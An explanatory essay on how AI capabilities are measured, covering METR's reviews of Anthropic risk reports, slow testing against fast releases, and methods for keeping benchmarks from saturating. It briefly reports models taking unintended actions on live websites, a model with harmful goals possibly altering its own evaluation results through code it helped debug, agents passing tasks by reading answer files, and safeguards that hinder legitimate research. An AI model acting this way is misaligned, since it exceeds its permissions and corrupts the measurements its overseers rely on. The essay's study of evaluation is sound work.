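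In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding further unintended actions by its models on real websites, as it reported that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The suspension reduces the danger, but it also rules out tests that depend on the live web, such as GAIA. Until developers find a safer way to test their agents on the live web, they will know less about how the agents behave there.

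### Testing takes longer than releasing

METR needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Testing those four one after another would take METR four to eight weeks, not counting any other company's models.

Deeper reviews take much longer:

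| METR's work | Subject | When it was finished |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | 8 May, three months after Opus 4.6's release |
| Review of the August risk report | Models that existed on 15 July | 5 November, 16 weeks later |
| Study of acceleration at Anthropic | Progress up to October | 5 November, after 11 weeks inside the company |

METR (2026) published the first of these after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and the review states that its conclusions don't apply to that model. METR's earlier chart suggested that the length of task agents can manage doubles every four months. If that rate holds, when a review is published three months late, the newest agents can handle tasks about 70% longer than the agents it covers.

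Unreleased models widen the gap between capability and measurement. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, two of them while METR was working there. Staff were already using the strongest one in their research. A test just before release can protect the public from a dangerous product, but it comes too late for risks inside the company, such as theft of the model or sabotage of the next one.

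Time pressure affects the tests too. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that a model with harmful goals could use those changes to alter its own results. It judged this risk small for Opus 4.6.

### Two kinds of mistake

A developer that underestimates what a model can do may leave out safeguards that people need. The model may then be easier to steal and easier for criminals to use. It may also do something its developer didn't intend without anyone watching closely enough.

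Overestimating a model does a different kind of harm. A company that takes a 12-hour time horizon to mean an agent can be left alone for 12 hours of work will find mistakes late or not at all. Developers may also restrict a model more than its abilities justify. Anthropic acknowledged that its new cybersecurity safeguards could hinder legitimate research and defence. Safeguards can also make ability harder to measure, as when later ones prevented Claude Fable 5 from being tested on ProgramBench.

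A single score can lead people to underestimate a model for one purpose and overestimate it for another. For example, an agent that succeeds once in ten tries is useless to an airline but may be good enough for a hacker.

How sure a developer has to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If safeguards cost $C$ and would prevent harm of $H$ from a model that has crossed the threshold, they are worth adding when the chance $p$ that it has crossed satisfies

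$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of safeguards, the developer should add them once the chance of harm reaches 5%. Anthropic's staff survey couldn't inform that kind of decision because its lowest answer option covered 0% to 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely" (less than 1%) or letting people write in any percentage.

Nobody knows $C$ or $H$ with much precision, and people who fear an AI catastrophe will choose a far higher $H$ than people who doubt one is possible. But the formula shows why developers might have good reason to treat a model as above a threshold even when they rightly believe it is probably below.

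### Can people and monitoring replace the tests?

Biology offers the best case for relying on experts. Anthropic had experts with doctorates write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some of them with Claude's help. Experts using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have stopped treating the result as reassuring if the average had fallen to 1.8. Opus 4.6 had exceeded the thresholds on all six of the company's short computational biology tasks, so those automated tests couldn't offer reassurance, but the trial still could.

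It had weaknesses too. Anthropic had lowered the threshold from 4.5 errors to 1.8, which makes it harder for a model to cause alarm, though Opus 4.6 would not have crossed either threshold. The company explained that the lower figure better reflects how hard it is to carry out a protocol in a real laboratory. The time allowed also varied between two and four days across successive trials, so small differences between models mean little.

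Surveys of productivity are much less reliable. In informal polls in October, staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. Developers in METR's own 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to disclose the exact survey questions and how long people spent answering, or to stop printing such figures in system cards.

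Records of work avoid the problem of self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but agents may write longer code or code that nobody would have bothered to write. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

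Monitoring can also catch behavior that no test covered. But it records only what agents actually do, so it can miss abilities that a safety threshold is meant to cover. A model may have an ability for months before any user thinks to ask for it. The months of public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6 are good evidence that nobody had automated a field of research with it, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't be used that way.

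METR's study shows how much an outside team can learn when a company lets it combine interviews, polls, code records and benchmark scores. Each source had obvious flaws, but most supported the same conclusion. This approach depends on the company's cooperation, and Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Its redactions also kept the public from checking most of the reasoning. The terms have improved somewhat. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review altogether, but in November METR reported that the company could only redact it, and METR could tell readers when a redaction affected its findings.

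## Can benchmarks be made to last longer?

Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff to judge Claude Opus 4.6 because most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model. Test designers can delay this by writing harder tasks, replacing the ones agents have mastered, or choosing problems with no maximum score. They can also keep an old test and measure more than the share of tasks passed.

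### Starting harder

Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench, advises benchmark designers to aim for a very low score at launch. El Filali and Bedar draw on his advice and recommend that the best models score 0.1% to 10%. They consider a test on which models start at 80% already obsolete. Press suggests imagining a test on which models would score −200%, with questions so hard that "even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero" (quoted in *State of Benchmarks*).

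No test can record a negative score, so the −200% stands for progress that models must make before their scores rise above zero. Until then, the test can't rank them. The wait can be short. Every model scored zero when ProgramBench came out, but Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5.5 became the first to solve a task about a week after launch.

A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last, either. At launch, the best model scored 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks and below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, yet τ-bench lasted longer. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests one possible reason. A test's tasks may be so similar in difficulty that models fail nearly all of them until they can pass nearly all of them. A test should last longer if its tasks range from feasible to far beyond what current models can do.

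Vetting questions carefully seems to help too. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, says that the science test GPQA lasted about two years, even though a new kind of reasoning model arrived during that time. Several experts had reviewed each question, and specialists in other fields had tried to answer it.

Very hard tasks are also more likely to be faulty. Designers often run a strong model on a pool of candidate tasks and keep the ones it fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are impossible and the model solves 90% of the rest. The designers would keep 95 sound tasks and 50 broken ones, so about a third of the finished test would be impossible. Dong and colleagues reviewed computer-use agents' recorded failures and attributed about one in seven to the task or the grader, even though those tests hadn't been deliberately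 filtered this way.

Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42 in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, adds that this filter exaggerates later progress, because the model fails some tasks only by bad luck. If $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given task, its expected score when it retakes the chosen tasks is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average of } (1-p)}$$

with both averages taken over all the candidates. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the candidates, never solves 20%, and solves the other 20% half the time. It fails 30% of them in one run, and the designers announce a test on which it scores zero. If they ran the same model again, it would score about 17%. Several runs per task before the selection would shrink this effect.

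Goel recommends that designers try to raise the score themselves before launch, by tuning scaffolds, training small models or asking a coding agent to look for shortcuts. Such a check might catch a weakness like the one in PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small model. People read its scores as a sign of how well AI can do AI research, but the leading agents mostly train the small model on a stronger model's answers. A developer building the world's strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so this skill matters less for judging AI's research ability.

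### Renewing the tasks

In 2020 Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a website where people wrote questions meant to fool a current language model. Questions that fooled it went into a new dataset, developers trained better models, and people tried to fool those. The test could always get harder, but a score from one round meant little in the next, because each round's questions had fooled a different model.

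*AutoBencher* (2024) uses a language model to write the questions. It searches for sets of important questions that are difficult for current models and that rank models differently than older tests do. The model has access to relevant documents when it writes the questions, which makes its answer key more reliable.

Other tests, such as LiveBench and Claw-Eval-Live, renew their tasks on a schedule. Programming tests that do this can use bug fixes that appeared after a model's training ended, which protects against memorised answers. But if an agent scores 70% in spring and its successor scores 65% in summer, the new agent may be worse or the new tasks may be harder. Testers can tell which only by running some agents on both sets of tasks.

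### A benchmark that hardens by rule

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built a test that becomes harder as its agents improve. The agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They also rewrite their own prompts, tools and working methods, while the proof checker stays fixed. Each generation goes through these steps:

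1. The system creates up to three new agents and runs them on 76 tasks.
2. If the best agent, the champion, solves more than 30% of the tasks, the benchmark changes. Otherwise it stays the same.
3. The system retires up to six tasks. It can retire a task only if every agent in that generation solved it.
4. Each replacement comes from the same level of difficulty, or from the next level up if the champion solves at least 70% of the current one.
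5. The champion takes the new benchmark, and its result sets the conversion to the old scale.

The three levels are simple warm-up exercises, school competition problems and problems from the Putnam, a university contest. A new task counts as unsolved until an agent has tried it, so each swap to a harder level lowers the champion's success rate on the old level. The swaps stop once that rate falls below 70%, which makes the next level less likely to fill up too quickly.

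After 15 generations, Li and colleagues gave selected agents 244 competition problems that the system had never used. The original agent solved 12.7% and the best evolved agent solved 45.1%. In a second run with a fixed benchmark, the best agent solved 32.0%. They explain that once agents had mastered part of the fixed set, new versions gained little from learning anything else.

The comparison is weaker than the 13-point gap suggests. Li and colleagues ran each system once, and they tried nine agents from the changing benchmark on the unseen problems but only two from the fixed one. The best of nine agents will tend to beat the best of two even if both systems work equally well.

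### What a single anchor preserves

To compare agents across versions, the system multiplies each score by a difficulty coefficient $c$. After each change,

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{champion's score on the old benchmark}}{\text{champion's score on the new benchmark}}$$

The system also sets a minimum for the last score so that a very bad result can't make $c$ grow too large. If the champion drops from 40% to 32%, $c$ rises from 1 to 1.25. Another agent that scores 24% on the new benchmark then gets an adjusted score of 30%.

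This keeps the champion's own score the same by construction. It works for other agents only if the change lowers their scores by the same proportion, and the retirement rule makes that unlikely. Suppose the system retires six tasks that everyone solved, and neither of two agents can solve the replacements:

| | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | After × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 30 | 24 | 30 |
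| Weaker agent | 12 | 6 | 7.5 |

The weaker agent is exactly as good as before, but its adjusted score has fallen by more than a third.

Luck causes another error. An agent becomes champion partly because it had a good run, so it would probably score a little lower next time even on equally hard tasks. The formula counts that drop as extra difficulty. The coefficient rose 11 times, from 1.00 to 3.17. If luck had inflated the coefficient by 5% at each rise, the final figure should have been about 1.85.

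The published results suggest that such errors were large. An agent from generation 2 solved 61.8% of its benchmark, and one from generation 9 solved 32.9% of a harder version. Multiplying these scores by the coefficients for those generations, 1.11 and 2.07, gives both agents an adjusted score of about 68%. But on the unseen problems, the earlier agent solved 38.9% and the later one 11.9%.

Running several agents of different strength on both versions would show whether one coefficient fits them all. But if the new tasks required a different skill, no single number could convert the scores. Li and colleagues used the fixed set of unseen problems for their main comparison, so the changing benchmark served mainly as a training programme. The fixed set won't last either, because Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed proof system, has already solved 99.2% of it.

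### Contests, speed-ups and larger programs

In CodeClash, from the SWE-bench team, agents write programs that compete against each other and revise them between rounds. As opponents improve, winning gets harder without anyone writing new tasks. Contests like this usually turn wins into a rating, as chess does. On the Elo scale, an agent rated $d$ points above its opponent should win with probability

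$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Ratings have no maximum, but they measure agents only against one another, so if every agent improved equally, no rating would change. Old agents can stay in the contest as a fixed reference until newer ones beat them every time. After that, agents of intermediate strength have to link old and new. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time, so if one agent leads a second by 400 points and the second leads a third by 400, the first should beat the third about 99% of the time. That holds only if strength is a single quantity. If three strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings can describe their results.

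AlgoTune, which has agents speed up numerical programs, needs no opponent. A fourfold speedup over the reference program scores higher than a twofold one, and the scale doesn't stop at a pass mark. Such a test still has a ceiling, because every program takes some time to run, though its designers may not know where that ceiling is. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, for example, nobody can make the program more than ten times faster.

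MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has agents recreate programs without seeing the source code, as ProgramBench does. It increases the difficulty by using larger programs, which can range from a ten-line utility to, in principle, an operating system with tens of millions of lines.

Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, told Epoch AI he had expected it to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks before its release. They recreated a text converter whose original has about 16,000 lines of code, a task he guessed would take an unaided engineer weeks. They hadn't finished the hardest programs, of around 100,000 lines, and he didn't know whether a larger budget would let them. Adding larger programs is easier than inventing a new kind of test, but someone still has to prepare each one and make sure the task is fair.

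### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* Open Problems consists of 50 unsolved math problems. For each, a mathematician writes a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check such a grid in moments, but nobody knew how to build one.

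In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch provisionally counts it as solved by AI. Epoch initially credited people with solving another problem, about the Mathieu group M23, because the mathematicians who solved it said they couldn't separate their reasoning from the AI's. After more cases like this, Epoch added a "human + AI" label in September. The benchmark therefore records what AI has helped to solve rather than what a model can solve alone.

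A correct answer to an open mathematics problem is new mathematics, so it is valuable even if a developer worked hard to get it. By contrast, training on the format of an exam can raise a model's score without making the model more useful. Goodhart's law is therefore much weaker for open problems, provided that the program that checks the answers is sound and the problem matters.

Epoch has had trouble with both conditions. Between March and September it removed five problems:

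- Two had checking programs that might miss correct solutions.
- Two turned out not to be important enough. One of these was probably the first that AI solved, a conjecture described in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.
- One asked for a counterexample that may be too large for the program to check, or may not exist.

The last of these might have stayed on the list for years as evidence of a limit on AI, even though it only reflected a flaw in the task.

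Announced solutions also don't show how often models fail. To measure this, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests models on 68 unsolved problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Every model works alone, with the same budget, and must write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with $300 per problem. Four other models solved none.

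With larger budgets and other changes to the set-up, Astra solved three more. It solved the original two in all ten attempts at them, always for less than $300, while every solution to the other three cost more. The 3% therefore looks fairly stable for Astra at this budget, but it isn't a limit on what the model can do.

Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the task harder than solving the problem, so a model could find an important proof and still score zero. Epoch cites an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem, which took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean because the proof used a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

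The supply of open problems may run out sooner than it seems. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of these results are full solutions, so a single release solved about 6% of the list. Each took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

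Each problem also stops being a reliable test once it is solved, because later models may have read the solution. Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training ended and compare models on the rest. The remaining set will be smaller and probably harder, so a later model could improve without scoring higher.

### Measuring more on an old test

Nadgir and colleagues argue that designers often replace a benchmark too soon. They kept using CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the analysis from a published paper, after scores had come close to the maximum. They read the agents' logs for a set of 45 tasks and found 15 that were faulty and 20 that agents could pass by a shortcut. In some cases, an agent could read the answer in a results file that came with the code, without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems.

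The team repaired or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Accuracy was still saturated, with the best agent at 100% and the next four at 97.4%. The top agents also tied on 19 tasks from a different mix of fields, including physics and engineering. The tie is good evidence that they can do similar work in other fields, but it doesn't show that they are equally good at it, because in a set that small, a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

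Other measurements still separated the agents. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4%, the same as GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, and cost about 60% less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two different scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one scaffold, so choosing the right scaffold for each task would give either model a perfect score.

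In the logs, agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the analysis from scratch. The agents were also poor judges of their own work. When five of them were run repeatedly, they passed 93% of attempts but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence predicted which attempts had succeeded no better than chance, so a user would have to check every result even though most were right.

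Nadgir and colleagues then measured how much an agent helps people. Five members of the team tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, making 25 attempts with GPT-5.4 and 25 without. The attempts without it took 2.11 times as long. The true gain may be larger, because five of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the aided ones did. But the team had no independently verified answers for these papers, so the trial measured only speed, not accuracy. The participants were also a narrow group of five data scientists.

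This approach keeps the old record and gives buyers information that a pass rate leaves out. It can't show whether the next model can do harder work, so a developer deciding on safeguards would need another test.

### Who pays

Epoch's largest expense for Open Problems is paying mathematicians to write the questions and the checking programs. Timing people on tasks is also expensive. Thirty tasks of 40 hours each, with three people per task at $150 an hour, would cost $540,000. Each run of the finished test adds to the expense. One pass through the 68 Erdős problems costs about $20,000, and the full set of attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost over $220,000.

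AI helps with some of this work. Adamczewski guesses that it roughly doubles his speed, though he notes that people are bad at judging such gains. Burnham finds it much less useful for thinking of good problems, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

Burnham therefore suggests trying a few sample tasks by hand before building a large test. If an agent solves them in an afternoon, the designers have lost little. He also notes that the International Mathematical Olympiad's own graders marked a Google model's proofs without knowing whose they were, and that journals or writing prizes could judge other work the same way. But some fields already have too few reviewers, so AI companies might have to pay for the reviewers' extra time.

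Much of the money for benchmarks comes from organizations with an interest in the results. Schmidt Sciences, a charity, supports Open Problems, but Snorkel AI, which has committed $3 million to grants for new benchmarks, sells data to AI developers. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and is the only buyer so far of the checking programs for Open Problems, which Epoch owns and develops independently. Access to these programs does little harm when a problem is truly open, because the buyer still has to find the answer, but similar access on a test with a hidden answer key could be a large advantage.

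| Remedy | Headroom | Comparison over time | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start harder | Large, but can disappear within months | Good while the tasks stay fixed | Depends on the tasks | Expert authors and checks for faults |
| Renew tasks | Returns if new tasks are harder | Needs agents that take both versions | High if tasks come from current work | Constant writing and auditing |
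| Harden by rule | Lasts as long as the pool of tasks | Poor with a single anchor | Only work a program can check | A large pool and repeated runs |
| Contests | No fixed maximum | Only relative to opponents | Often games | Many matches |
| Speed-ups | Until programs near their limit | Good on the same hardware | High where speed matters | Reference solutions and controlled timing |
| Unsolved problems | Large, but each counts once | Weak as problems drop out | High for research | Specialists and long runs |
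| Keep the test, measure more | None for accuracy, some for cost and reliability | Best | Same as the original | Repeated runs and reading logs |

Forecasters most need results they can compare over time, while developers deciding on safeguards need tests hard enough to leave room for higher scores and can do without a long record. Running a small fixed test alongside a changing one would serve both, but only if testers keep the fixed tasks private and pay to rerun old agents whenever they update the changing test.
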